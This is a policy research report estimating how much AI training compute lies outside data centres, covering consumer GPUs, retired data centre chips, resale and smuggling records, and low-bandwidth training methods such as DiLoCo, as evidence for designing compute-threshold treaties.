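Steam's monthly survey results can be erratic, with shares changing faster than real ownership could. Khan reports in *Latest Steam Hardware Survey Reveals NVIDIA RTX 5070 Share Grew by 228%* that the RTX 5070's share jumped from 2.87% to 9.42% in February 2026. By July the RTX 3060 was the most common card again, with less than 4%.

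Errors like this have a fairly small effect on the average speed. If the RTX 5070's share in the December list had been 9.42% instead of 2.28%, the average for the 30 cards would have risen only from 36 to 39 TFLOP/s. A range of 30 to 50 TFLOP/s for the average card allows for larger errors.

### Adding it up

The calculation is:

total H100e = working cards × average speed per card ÷ 990

where the average speed is the sum of each model's share multiplied by its speed.

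| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long a card lasts | 3 years | 5 years | 7 years |
| Working cards | 180 million | 300 million | 420 million |
| Average speed (TFLOP/s, 16-bit) | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Total operations per second | 5.4 × 10^21 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 2.1 × 10^22 |
| Total in H100e | 5.5 million | 12 million | 21 million |

The lifetime of a card affects the total most. With other inputs at their middle values, increasing the lifetime from three years to seven raises the total from 7 million to 17 million H100e. Increasing the average speed from 30 to 50 TFLOP/s raises it only from 9 million to 15 million.

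The true range is probably narrower than the table suggests, because the longer cards last, the slower the average card is. A three-year lifetime means fewer cards, but nearly all of them are recent and fast. Extending the lifetime to seven years adds only older, slower cards, such as the GTX 1650 from 2019. It takes about twenty of those to match one RTX 5070.

Using Nvidia's higher speeds for 16-bit running totals would almost double the middle case, to about 24 million H100e, but those speeds don't apply to normal training.

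### Compared with data centre chips

Epoch AI's count of data centre AI chips has more than doubled since the January 2026 figure of over 15 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at about 12 million H100e by mid-2025 and 20 million by the end of that year. Growth then continued at a similar pace. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, reports a 2.6-fold rise in total 8-bit computing power, which the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) dates to between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. Multiplying 12 million by 2.6 gives about 31 million H100e by mid-2026.

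In the middle case, consumer GPUs make up about 28% of the combined total of 43 million H100e. Their share is 15% in the low case and 40% in the high case.

The two counts barely overlap. Epoch AI leaves out Nvidia's gaming GPUs and the L40, a lower-grade data centre card for which it found little sales information. The counts use different precisions, 8-bit for data centre chips and 16-bit for consumer GPUs, but Epoch AI considers this choice unimportant for most chips. Its total also includes chips that owners have retired or not yet installed. If installation takes about three months, only 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 were running by then.

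Gaming cards also seem to be more widely spread than data centre chips. The United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10% (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). In November 2026, 21.9% of surveyed Steam users had their language set to Simplified Chinese (IT之家, *Steam 2026 年 11 月软硬件调查报告发布*, 2026). Language is only a rough guide to where people live, but it suggests that China's share of gaming cards is well above its share of data centre chips. An agreement that covered only American data centres would therefore miss a larger share of consumer hardware than of data centre hardware.

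### A shrinking share of a growing total

Consumer GPUs had most of the world's GPU computing power as recently as 2023. In April of that year, AI Impacts estimated the combined speed of all GPUs and Google's TPUs at 3.98 × 10^21 operations per second, with a range from 1.41 × 10^21 to 7.77 × 10^21.

AI Impacts started from money rather than numbers of cards:

1. It took the amount that buyers spent on GPUs each year from consulting firms' market reports.
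2. It multiplied this by the speed that a dollar bought in that year.
3. It reduced each year's total to allow for broken chips, assuming that a GPU lasts six years on average.
4. It added up the years.

For TPUs, it used the published speed of one Google data centre and assumed that the six other sites had the same number of chips.

The spending figures are the weakest part. The market reports are behind paywalls, so AI Impacts couldn't fully check what they covered. At least one report seemed to include graphics built into processors.

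AI Impacts also added the 32-bit speed of GPUs to the 16-bit speed of TPUs. It justified this by pointing out that bfloat16, the TPUs' 16-bit format, covers the same range of values as 32-bit numbers, but that range has no bearing on how fast a chip calculates. Mixing the two has little effect on the total, because TPUs made up less than 1% of it.

Using 32-bit speeds is a bigger problem when estimating capacity for AI training, which mostly uses numbers with fewer bits. By Nvidia's specifications, an RTX 3060 is twice as fast at 16-bit as at 32-bit, while an A100 is 16 times as fast. A total based on 32-bit speeds therefore overstates gaming cards' share of the computing power available for training. In December 2024, AI Impacts added a warning that its figures probably reflect peak speeds, which chips rarely reach.

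The estimate still allows a rough comparison with data centre chips. If most of the total came from gaming cards, it was between 4 million H100e (if 16-bit numbers gave no speed-up) and 8 million (if they doubled the speed). The chips in Epoch AI's sales data from the start of 2022 to March 2023 add up to 0.4 million H100e. The data leave out earlier data centre chips and some manufacturers, but even with those included, consumer hardware would probably make up more than four-fifths of the combined total.

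The consumer share has therefore fallen from over 80% to less than 30% in a little over three years. In the middle case, data centre chips overtook consumer GPUs in the first half of 2025.

The share will almost certainly keep falling. At 2025's rate, manufacturers ship about 67 million consumer GPUs a year, including those in laptops. Even if every one were as fast as an RTX 5070, they would add 4.2 million H100e, compared with the 19 million that data centre chips added in the year to mid-2026. Jon Peddie Research now expects desktop card sales to fall by 9.1% a year, to 33.6 million in 2028. New cards also aren't always faster. In 2026, Nvidia brought back the 12 GB version of the RTX 3060, a card from 2021.

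Data centre growth has slowed but remains much faster. Epoch AI originally estimated that the computing power sold each quarter had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Bogaart and colleagues report Epoch's newer estimate of 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, quarterly sales double every nine months instead of every seven.

The falling share fits Shavit's expectation that newer chips would outpace unmonitored ones. But the total computing power of consumer GPUs is still growing, and Scher and colleagues consider the total more important than the share.

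### How much of it someone could use

Many of these cards have too little memory to be of much use in training a large model. The survey's memory figures seem to make them easy to exclude. In November 2026, 35.0% of surveyed PCs had 8 GB of graphics memory, 20.8% had 12 GB, 17.1% had 16 GB and 2.3% had 24 GB.

Those figures have been unreliable, though. Valve has acknowledged that its software misreported the memory on some cards, according to PC Gamer's *Valve owns up to inaccurate Steam hardware survey findings*. The share of PCs with 16 GB of graphics memory rose from 6.8% in August 2025 to 25.9% in July 2026, according to TechRadar's *Steam survey shows GPUs with 16GB are now the most popular*. HotHardware suspected that many of those PCs had only built-in graphics, which share the computer's main memory. The 16 GB share then dropped by 9.3 percentage points in November. If that drop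 were real, more than a third of the owners would have given up their cards within a few weeks.

The list of models is a better guide, since manufacturers publish how much memory each one has. Among the 30 most common cards of December 2025, about 27% had at least 12 GB, and these had about 45% of the group's computing power. Cards with at least 16 GB had about 17% of it. The survey doesn't distinguish between the 8 GB and 16 GB versions of the RTX 5060 Ti, so these figures assume equal numbers of each.

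If the same proportions hold for all consumer GPUs, the middle estimate of 12 million H100e falls to about 5.5 million for cards with at least 12 GB of memory, or 2 million for those with at least 16 GB. The right cut-off depends on the training method and the size of the model. An H100 has 80 GB.

The estimate should also exclude cards that are switched off or running games. There seems to be no good measurement of how many gaming PCs are on and idle at a given time. If a quarter were, cards with 12 GB or more of memory would provide about 1.4 million H100e. The figure would be 0.3 million at 5% and 2.8 million at 50%.

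Owners also have to agree to take part, or at least install the software. This affects the result far more than any other assumption:

| Consumer GPUs included | H100e (middle case) |
|---|---|
| All working cards | 12 million |
| Only those with at least 12 GB of memory | 5.5 million |
| Only if also switched on and idle (assumed: 25%) | 1.4 million |
| Only if the owner also takes part (assumed: 10%) | 140,000 |
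| Only if the owner also takes part (assumed: 1%) | 14,000 |
| Only if the owner also takes part (assumed: 0.1%) | 1,400 |

Past volunteer projects suggest that the lower rows are more realistic. Sevilla's figure for a network as fast as the largest of them is 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, or 2.3 × 10^18 per second. That equals about 2,300 H100s at full speed, or 4,700 at half of peak speed. Either way, it is less than a two-thousandth of the computing power in all working consumer GPUs. Payment could attract more owners than volunteering did, as Long expects, but reaching 140,000 H100e would take 60 times the 2,300.

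Scher and colleagues' proposal, one of the strictest, would ban training at a level of compute that 130 H100s could reach within 90 days. Even the bottom row, at 1,400 H100e, is equivalent to more than ten times that many chips. But cards connected over home internet can't work together as efficiently as chips in one building, so the number of cards alone doesn't determine how large a model their owners could train.

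## Older data centre chips: who holds them and why resale is hard to trace

There are far fewer older data centre chips than gaming cards, but each one is more useful for training. An A100 has 40 or 80 GB of memory, and most A100s came in servers that connect four or eight of them with fast links. Nvidia sold roughly 3.6 million V100s, A100s and H100s before 2024, including versions made for China. Probably 2 to 3.5 million of them still work, with a combined speed equal to that of 1.2 to 1.7 million H100s. Most are probably in large data centres. Nobody has counted the rest, and no public register shows who owns a chip after its first owner sells it.

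### How many Nvidia sold

Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's sales of each model from the company's revenue and typical chip prices. Between February 2022 and the end of 2023, Nvidia sold about 896,000 A100s and 121,000 A800s, a version of the A100 for the Chinese market. By the end of 2023 it had also sold about 928,000 H100s and 116,000 H800s, the Chinese version of the H100.

Nvidia had sold another 3.4 million H100s and H200s (an H100 with more memory) by October 2025. These are now legacy accelerators too, because Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips have replaced them. Most are probably still with their first owners, so the estimates below cover only chips sold before 2024.

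The sales data start in 2022, more than four years after Nvidia began selling the V100 and about a year and a half after it began selling the A100. An older estimate by Epoch AI helps to fill the gap by dividing Nvidia's data centre revenue among chip models according to the mix in known clusters. By this estimate, the combined computing power of the V100's generation peaked at 1.1 × 10^20 operations per second at 16-bit precision, and that of the A100's had reached 2.2 × 10^20 by the end of 2021. Dividing by each chip's speed gives about 880,000 V100s and 700,000 A100s. Adding later sales brings the total for the A100 and A800 to about 1.7 million.

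This figure could be well off, because the older estimate implies about twice as many A100s as the newer one for 2022 and 2023, the years both cover. The newer estimate is probably better, because it uses Nvidia's comments on which chips were selling. Its total for the H100 and H200 is also close to the 4 million that Nvidia has disclosed for sales outside China.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) estimates A100 production at 1.5 to 3 million. The estimate relies partly on a press report that Nvidia shipped 500,000 in the third quarter of 2023. Epoch AI's estimate for that quarter is only 55,000 A100s, plus 260,000 H100s, so the lower half of the range looks more likely.

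The sales data also leave out Nvidia's lower-end data centre cards. Epoch AI cites one analyst's forecast that the L40, released in early 2023, would bring in $2 to 3 billion of sales that year. If the cards cost about $8,000 each, that would be 250,000 to 375,000 cards, or the equivalent of 45,000 to 70,000 H100s. The data also omit cheaper cards such as the T4 and A16, some of which universities own.

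### Old chips lose share without disappearing

Epoch AI found that each generation's share of the total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips tends to fall below half about four years after its launch. The share held by the V100's generation, launched in 2017, fell to half in the second quarter of 2021. The share held by the A100's generation, launched in 2020, fell below half in early 2024.

The A100 generation's share fell from 87% at the end of 2022 to 21% at the end of 2024, more because newer chips arrived quickly than because older ones were retired. Its total computing power rose by about a tenth over the same two years. This supports Scher and colleagues' point, against Shavit, that a generation's share can shrink while its stock remains as large as ever.

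The H100 and its variants fell below half of Nvidia's total computing power sooner, in the third quarter of 2025, about three years after the first deliveries. This estimate is based on Epoch AI's sales data, using 8-bit speeds. Hardly any of those chips were old enough to have worn out by then.

### How long a chip lasts

An owner may stop using a chip because it breaks or because they have something better, but only breakage removes it from the world's stock.

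The longest record of breakdowns comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. In *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020) studied its 18,688 GPUs, which ran for nearly seven years, covering more than 100,000 GPU-years of operation. The laboratory had to carry out three rounds of repairs, two on the mechanical assembly and one on the circuit boards. The researchers found that reliability depended on how well each GPU shed its heat.

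*Applied Statistics in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that two kinds of fault could lead the laboratory to replace a GPU: a memory error or a lost connection to the server's main processor. *SSH-Net* (2026), a later analysis of the Titan data, covers 19,319 GPUs, including replacements. The first failure was a memory error in 3,093 of these and a lost connection in 1,127. The other 78% had neither fault while they were under observation, which lasted about five years on average.

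Epoch AI cites a much worse figure for Titan, a failure every 2.9 years per GPU. At that rate, Titan would have had about 35,000 failures in 100,000 GPU-years, but only 4,220 of its GPUs had at least one failure of either kind. Epoch AI treats the figure as a lower bound on lifetime, because a GPU can often be used again after a failure. Titan's repair history also makes it a poor guide to other machines.

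Newer chips seem to fail less often. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100s, and GPU problems caused 58.7% of them, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). That is about one GPU problem per chip every ten years. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports that a later run on 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers, and that faults in GPU memory or computing circuits caused about 30% of them. With eight GPUs to a server, that is one such fault per chip every 31 years.

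These were interruptions, and many of the chips involved were probably still usable. But both clusters were fairly new, so their failure rates can't show how quickly chips wear out in their seventh or eighth year.

It is harder to predict when owners will decide to retire their chips. In 2025, Alphabet spread the cost of its servers over six years in its accounts and Meta over five and a half, but a company can keep a server longer. Microsoft's Azure cloud withdrew its main V100 machines in September 2025, about seven and a half years after introducing them. Replacing old chips can save electricity, since an A100 uses about 2.7 times as much energy per operation as a Blackwell B200, based on the power ratings in Epoch AI's sales data. But new chips are in short supply, which gives owners a reason to keep the old ones. Epoch AI thinks many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are still in service,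 though it describes their exact lifetimes as controversial.

The table shows how many chips would still work at the end of 2026 if the average lifetime were three, five or nine years, the values Epoch AI tested. The estimates use Epoch AI's assumption that lifetimes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 years.

| Chips sold before 2024 | Sold | Working if average life is 3 years | 5 years | 9 years |
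|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 880,000 | under 10,000 | 90,000 | 750,000 |
| A100 and A800 | 1.7 million | 250,000 | 950,000 | 1.7 million |
| H100 and H800 | 1.04 million | 420,000 | 890,000 | 1.04 million |
| Total in H100e (16-bit) | 1.7 million | 0.5 million | 1.2 million | 1.7 million |

Three years is almost certainly too short. It would leave almost no V100s, yet six of nine Australian research institutions were still running them in October 2024, and two still had P100s, a chip from 2016. The failure rates at Meta point towards the right-hand column. The five-year column allows for owners scrapping chips that still work.

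V100s hardly affect the total. Even if 750,000 survive, they add only 95,000 H100e. The number of early H100s affects the total much more, and owners may resell these chips over the next few years.

The middle total of 1.2 million H100e is about 4% of the 31 million H100e of data centre chips sold worldwide by mid-2026, and a tenth of the estimate for all consumer GPUs. But it is close to the 1.4 million H100e of gaming cards that have at least 12 GB of memory and might be switched on and idle. The two pools therefore differ less in the computing power they could supply for training than in their total size.

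### Universities and public laboratories

Governments and universities used to own most of the largest AI machines. According to Pilz and colleagues, the public sector's share of AI supercomputer performance fell from about 60% in 2019 to 15% in 2025. The true share is probably lower, because public owners publish more about their machines than companies do.

Lists of supercomputers miss most older data centre chips. Pilz and colleagues' dataset covers 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It also excludes any system with less than 1% of the speed of the leading one, which by March 2025 meant anything below about 2,000 H100e. Pilz and colleagues located 234,000 A100s, which would be about 14% of the 1.7 million sold. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), which tracks a smaller set of systems, listed 41,208 A100s as of July 2026. According to the index,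 national supercomputers are easy to count exactly, but the larger private fleets have to be estimated.

The Top500, the best-known ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, is far from a complete list even of university clusters. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) identified 87 academic clusters, of which only 14 appear in the Top500.

Australia has something closer to a census. Kitaeff, Betbeder-Matibet and colleagues (2025), in *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia*, collected figures from eight universities and the national science agency, CSIRO. Together the nine had about 2,200 GPUs in October 2024:

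| Institution | GPUs | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Monash University | 490 | H100, A100, A40, A16, P4, T4, V100 |
| CSIRO | 444 | H100 |
| University of Melbourne | 408 | 80% A100, 15% H100, 5% V100 |
| Swinburne University | 300 | P100, A100, V100 |
| University of Adelaide | 200 | A100 |
| UNSW Sydney | 117 | A100, V100, L40S, H200 |
| University of Queensland | 114 | A100, A16, L40, L40S, H100, MI210, MI300X |
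| University of Sydney | 108 | V100 |
| University of Western Australia | 38 | V100, A100, P100, MI210 |

If the GPUs in the mixed clusters average a quarter of an H100 each, the nine institutions had about 950 H100e, nearly half of it in CSIRO's H100s. Australia produces roughly 2 to 3% of the world's research papers. If it also has 2 to 3% of the world's institutional research GPUs, similar clusters worldwide had 30,000 to 50,000 H100e in late 2024. This estimate is crude and leaves out national supercomputing centres, but it suggests that universities hold only a few per cent of the working legacy chips.

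Scher and colleagues' treaty, with its threshold of 16 H100e, would cover most of the computing power in the Australian universities' central clusters. Sydney's 108 V100s come to 13.6 H100e, and Western Australia's 38 GPUs to about 12 at most, so neither university would have to declare its cluster. Most of the others would, including Adelaide, whose 200 A100s are about four times the limit.

It would cover much less of what individual research groups own. American researchers use lab workstations and small lab clusters as well as shared machines, according to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024). The lab machines contain anything from gaming cards such as the RTX 4090 to V100s and A100s. Individual professors usually buy these machines with their own grants, so a university's computing department may not know about all of them.

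Surveys suggest that most of these holdings are small. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) asked about 50 academic researchers which GPUs they could use and how many. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), the typical respondent to that survey could use about four at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) surveyed natural language processing researchers, including some in industry, and found that 62% had access to fewer than eight GPUs. Fifteen people, or 6.6% of the participants, had access to 86% of the roughly 11,200 GPUs reported.

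The surveys measure access to chips rather than ownership. Ten researchers who share one cluster may each report all of it, and someone with access to four GPUs may be using a small part of a machine with hundreds. The surveys are good evidence that a typical academic couldn't train a large model alone, but their answers can't be added up to get the total number of chips.

Universities still use old chips heavily. Air Street Press projects that 15,327 AI papers will mention the A100 in 2026, almost the same as in 2025 and well above the 9,823 for the H100 and H200. Mentions of the V100, however, fell by 34%, so researchers seem to be using it less.

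### Nobody has counted what small firms own

There is no count of AI chips in small businesses, in any country or worldwide. The closest figure is the share left after subtracting the biggest owners. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five largest cloud and internet companies, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The other 29% belonged to everyone else, including Chinese companies, xAI, dozens of smaller cloud companies, government-backed projects, research laboratories and ordinary businesses. Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the smaller owners, so it can't say how much of the 29% small businesses hold.

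The five companies' share of older chips was probably smaller. Epoch AI estimates that they accounted for about half of Nvidia's revenue from its main AI chips from 2023 to 2025. If their share of all the chips in the table was the same, up to 600,000 of the 1.2 million working H100e went to other buyers.

The 600,000 is an upper limit on what small owners bought new. The real figure is probably far lower, because much of the 600,000 went to Chinese internet companies and large specialist clouds, which run big data centres. Pilz and colleagues expect the vast majority of AI chips to be in supercomputers large enough to meet their definition. If small firms and individuals had 5% of the working stock, they would own 60,000 H100e, but no evidence shows whether 5% is too high or too low.

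### From retirement to a new owner

When a cloud company or university replaces a server, it can reuse the old one, scrap it or sell it. The University of Paderborn and Fulda University of Applied Sciences, for example, make retired systems available for teaching. Other machines go to a broker, a firm that buys used equipment in bulk. The broker may sell whole servers or pass them to a refurbisher, which tests and repairs the parts. The new owner may be another cloud company, a small business or a private buyer on an auction site.

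Most of these steps leave a record, but in a different place each time:

| Step | Usual record | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | Order and delivery documents | Nvidia, a server maker or a distributor |
| Use | List of equipment | The owner |
| Retirement | Disposal record or sales invoice | The owner and the broker |
| Refurbishing | Test results, often with serial numbers | The refurbisher |
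| Resale | Invoice, or nothing after a private sale | The seller and the buyer |
| Export | Customs declaration | The government |

Only the customs declaration routinely reaches a government, and it exists only if the chip crosses a border. Customs records are good for measuring trade between countries, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* describes a database that uses them to estimate each country's share of AI computing power. They can't show which company inside the country has the chips a year later.

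Even when a chip is first sold, Nvidia's accounts may not show who will use it, because Nvidia often sells through server makers and distributors, as Epoch AI explains. Heim and Pilz suggest tracking a dozen large companies, but that would not solve the problem for other buyers.

An investigator with legal powers could trace one chip from invoice to invoice if each firm had kept its records. Finding everyone who now owns an A100 would be much harder, because it would take the records of every broker, refurbisher and private seller. A register of chips or a way to verify their location could make future sales easier to trace.

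There are no reliable statistics on how many data centre chips are resold. Epoch AI estimates a rough upper limit by assuming that chips stay with their first owner for three years and that total computing power grows 2.3-fold a year. Under those assumptions, second-hand chips make up at most 1/2.3^3, or about one-twelfth, of today's total computing power, because all of them are at least three years old. The actual share must be lower, because many owners keep their chips for longer than three years.

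The evidence on prices is nearly as thin. Epoch AI refers to anecdotal reports that A100s and H100s sold for about half their original price two years after release, which fits a fall of 30% a year. A new A100 cost $10,000 to $15,000 in 2022 and 2023. At that rate of decline, a $12,000 chip would be worth about $2,900 after four years. Fifty of them, just under the treaty's limit, would cost about $145,000, compared with the $500,000 Scher and colleagues gave for 16 new H100s. The chip shortage may have kept actual prices higher.

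The supply of used chips should grow considerably. The 3.4 million H100s and H200s sold in 2024 and 2025 will come up for resale between 2028 and 2031 if owners replace them after four to six years. Their combined computing power, 3.4 million H100e, is almost three times that of all the older chips in the middle case.

### What happened to Ethereum's graphics cards

The largest known release of used GPUs came from cryptocurrency mining. Until 15 September 2022, people earned the currency Ethereum by running repetitive calculations, mostly on gaming cards. Ethereum then switched to a system that doesn't need these calculations, and miners immediately lost the main source of income from their cards.

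Anyone could work out the total amount of mining from Ethereum's public records. Just before the switch, miners were performing about 900 trillion calculations (hashes) per second. An RTX 3070, a popular mining card, performed about 60 million, so matching the total would have taken around 15 million of them. The real number of cards could be lower, because some miners used specialised machines, or higher, because many used older and slower cards. Fifteen million RTX 3070s are about as fast as 600,000 H100s in 16-bit training.

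Nobody could say where those cards were. Ethereum's records identified accounts and payments but not hardware or physical addresses. Some miners switched to smaller currencies, some kept their cards, and many sold them to gamers and dealers. Nobody published a count of how many did each.

Even Nvidia couldn't tell how many of its cards had gone to miners. Its gaming revenue in the quarter to July 2022 was a third lower than a year earlier, and it told investors it couldn't quantify how much of the fall was due to mining. A few months before, it had paid $5.5 million to settle charges by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which found that it had failed to disclose how much mining had contributed to the growth of its gaming sales in 2017.

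Ethereum mining supports both sides of the argument about unmonitored chips. Payment persuaded owners to put millions of gaming cards to work on a shared task, as Long expects to happen with AI. But mining needed almost no communication between cards, and most cards with 8 GB of memory could do it, so it is evidence of how many owners would join a network, not of what the network could train. It is clearer evidence that such computing is hard to trace, because governments and the cards' own maker knew roughly how much was going on but not who was doing it, and they could no longer estimate even the total once mining stopped.

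### Export controls on gaming cards

In October 2023, the United States extended its chip export controls to the fastest gaming cards. The new rule covered chips with a total processing performance of at least 4,800, and the RTX 4090 scores about 5,280. Nvidia then needed government permission to ship the card to China. By the end of the year, the company had introduced the RTX 4090 D, a slightly slower version below the limit.

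The controls didn't apply to cards that were already in China. Within weeks, technology news sites showed workshops there removing the chips from RTX 4090 gaming cards and putting them on slimmer boards that fit into servers. Later versions had 48 GB of memory, twice as much as the original card. There is no reliable count of how many cards the workshops converted.

The conversions weaken two assumptions that make gaming cards look harmless. One is that a card sold for games will stay in a home computer, usually as its only card. The other is that a card's memory is fixed at the factory, so researchers can rule out a card based on how much it has.

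Court cases show how far ordinary business records can help trace chips. In August 2025, US prosecutors charged two people in California with sending Nvidia chips, including H100s and RTX 4090s, to China without licences. According to the prosecutors, one invoice named a customer in Singapore, but a US official couldn't find the company at its stated address. In October 2025, a Texas company pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, or around 6,000 chips at typical prices. The next month, prosecutors in Florida charged four people over exports that allegedly included 400 A100s.

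Investigators could build these cases because they had invoices, export papers and payments to examine. In the Florida case, however, prosecutors said the 400 A100s had already reached China by the time charges were brought. At 16-bit precision and half of peak speed, that many A100s would take about six months to perform 10^24 operations, the level at which Scher and colleagues would ban training.

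The cases also involve far fewer chips than estimates of total smuggling. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that Chinese companies may have smuggled more than 100,000 AI chips in 2024. Epoch AI counts smuggled chips separately in its ownership data and excludes them from its standard figures for China. The smuggled chips were expensive, recent models that governments were actively trying to control. But an owner who sells an old A100 to someone in the same country normally needs no licence, so investigators have no export records to find.

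## What limits training on many small, slowly connected machines

Scattered chips can train a large model together only if they exchange data fast enough. Home internet connections are thousands of times slower than the links between chips in a data centre, and most gaming cards have too little memory for a large model. Researchers have published ways around both problems, but each one requires extra computing power or limits which machines can take part.

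### One training step

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Training repeats the same step many thousands of times:

1. The machine runs a batch of text through the model, which predicts each next token.
2. It measures how wrong the predictions were. This measure is called the loss.
3. It works backwards through the model to calculate how a small change in each parameter (each of the model's internal numbers) would affect the loss. The result, called the gradient, contains one number per parameter.
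4. An optimiser, usually a method called Adam, uses the gradient to adjust every parameter slightly.

The simplest way to train on several machines is data parallelism. Each machine holds a full copy of the model and processes a different part of the batch. The machines then average their gradients so that every copy gets the same update. The gradient has one number for each of the model's parameters, so at every step each machine has to send and receive about as much data as the whole model contains.

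Epoch AI worked out how long this would take for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, over a home connection with a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second (Mbit/s). With 32 bits per number, and a factor of two for sending and receiving,

time per step = 2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds,

or about eight days. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. At 63 million tokens per step, that takes about 235,000 steps, so the exchanges alone would last roughly 5,000 years.

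At the same speed, machines that had to finish each exchange within ten minutes could train a model of only about 600 million parameters. Data centres avoid this problem with very fast links. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) estimates by simulation that chips training the 671-billion-parameter model this way would need a connection of 324 Gbit/s, about 5,400 times as fast as the home connection, to spend even half their time calculating.

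### How large a model fits on one card

Data parallelism also requires every machine to have enough memory for the whole model. Standard training with 32-bit numbers takes about 16 bytes per parameter: 4 for the parameter itself, 4 for its gradient and 8 for two running averages that Adam keeps. Generating text with a finished model takes much less, usually 2 bytes per parameter. Dividing a card's memory by these figures gives an upper limit on the size of the model:

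| Memory | Example | Largest model it can train | Largest model it can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB | RTX 4060 | 0.5 billion parameters | 4 billion |
| 24 GB | RTX 4090 | 1.5 billion | 12 billion |
| 80 GB | H100 | 5 billion | 40 billion |

The real limits are lower, because a card must also store intermediate results. One copy of the 671-billion-parameter model would take up 10.7 terabytes (TB) of memory during training, as much as 134 H100s or 447 RTX 4090s have.

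Owners can train a model twice as large if they keep Adam's running averages in the computer's main memory, because the card then needs only about 8 bytes per parameter. But even an RTX 4090 would still be limited to 3 billion parameters, and few gamers own a card with that much memory.

### Exchanging updates less often

Most current methods for slow connections build on DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind published in 2023. In DiLoCo, each worker (one machine, or a group of machines with fast links between them) trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before exchanging anything:

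1. All workers start with the same parameters and train separately, each on its own share of the data.
2. After a few hundred steps, each worker calculates how far its parameters have moved from the starting point.
3. The workers average these changes.
4. A second optimiser applies the average to the shared starting point, and everyone continues from the result.

The early experiments used models that were tiny by today's standards. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) trained models of 60 to 400 million parameters. In its main test, eight workers exchanged updates every 500 steps and reached a perplexity of 15.02 (a measure of prediction error, so lower is better). Ordinary data parallelism with the same amount of computation reached 15.30 and required 500 times as much communication. Exchanging updates less often raised perplexity somewhat. It was 2.9% higher with an exchange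 every 1,000 steps than with one every 50.

Exchanging updates every 500 steps would cut Epoch AI's figure of 5,000 years to about ten. It wouldn't help with memory, because each worker still needs a full copy of the model. DiLoCo raises memory use to about 24 bytes per parameter, because each worker also stores the shared starting point and the second optimiser's running average, though workers can keep these extra values in main memory.

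On its own, DiLoCo therefore suits small clusters of data centre chips better than single gaming cards. Fifty 80 GB A100s fall just under the 16 H100e limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Together they have 4 TB of memory, enough for a model with about 167 billion parameters at 24 bytes per parameter. Sixteen H100s have less than a third as much. A limit based only on speed doesn't account for this difference, which supports Rahman's proposal to limit a cluster's memory too.

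In the original DiLoCo, workers send the entire update at once, so they need a fast connection for a short time and have to wait until the exchange is over. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025), workers instead exchange a few layers of the model at a time, keep training while the data travels, and round each number to 4 bits before sending it.

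In a test of this method, a model with 1 billion parameters was trained on 25 billion tokens of text. The workers exchanged 1.1 TB in total, compared with 441 TB for data parallelism, and the loss was practically the same (2.66 against 2.67). On a 1 Gbit/s connection, training would take 0.88 hours instead of 109. With an infinitely fast connection, it would take 0.67 hours.

These results are less encouraging for home computers than they look. The main experiments used only two workers, each a group of chips joined by fast links. In a simulation of models with up to 100 billion parameters, the workers needed connections of 1 to 5 Gbit/s to spend 95% of their time calculating. That is 17 to 83 times the typical home upload speed.

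The changes also seem to depend on one another. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested a version in which workers kept training during an exchange but still exchanged the whole model at once. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way broke down after about 900 steps with one group of settings and about 500 with another. Exchanging a few layers at a time probably keeps training stable when updates arrive late. So the published savings can't simply be added together, and one change can't be assumed to work without the others.

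### Making each update smaller

Rounding each value in an update from 32 bits to 4 makes the update eight times smaller. In their 2025 experiments, Douillard and colleagues found no sign that this made the model worse. Leaving out some of the values did make it worse, especially when they chose which ones to omit at random.

Developers can reduce that harm by recording what they leave out and adding it to later updates. SparseLoCo, a more recent method, combines DiLoCo with rounding and sends only a fraction of the values.

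Epoch AI used INTELLECT-1, a 2024 training run by Prime Intellect, to estimate how much larger a run these methods could support. The machines in INTELLECT-1 exchanged 8-bit updates every 100 steps, alternating between about 38 minutes of calculation and 7 minutes of communication. If they sent 4-bit numbers and only a quarter of the values, the same connections could handle a model eight times as large. Developers usually increase training data in proportion to model size, so the run could use 64 times as much computation. Exchanging updates while the machines continue calculating might allow another fourfold increase.

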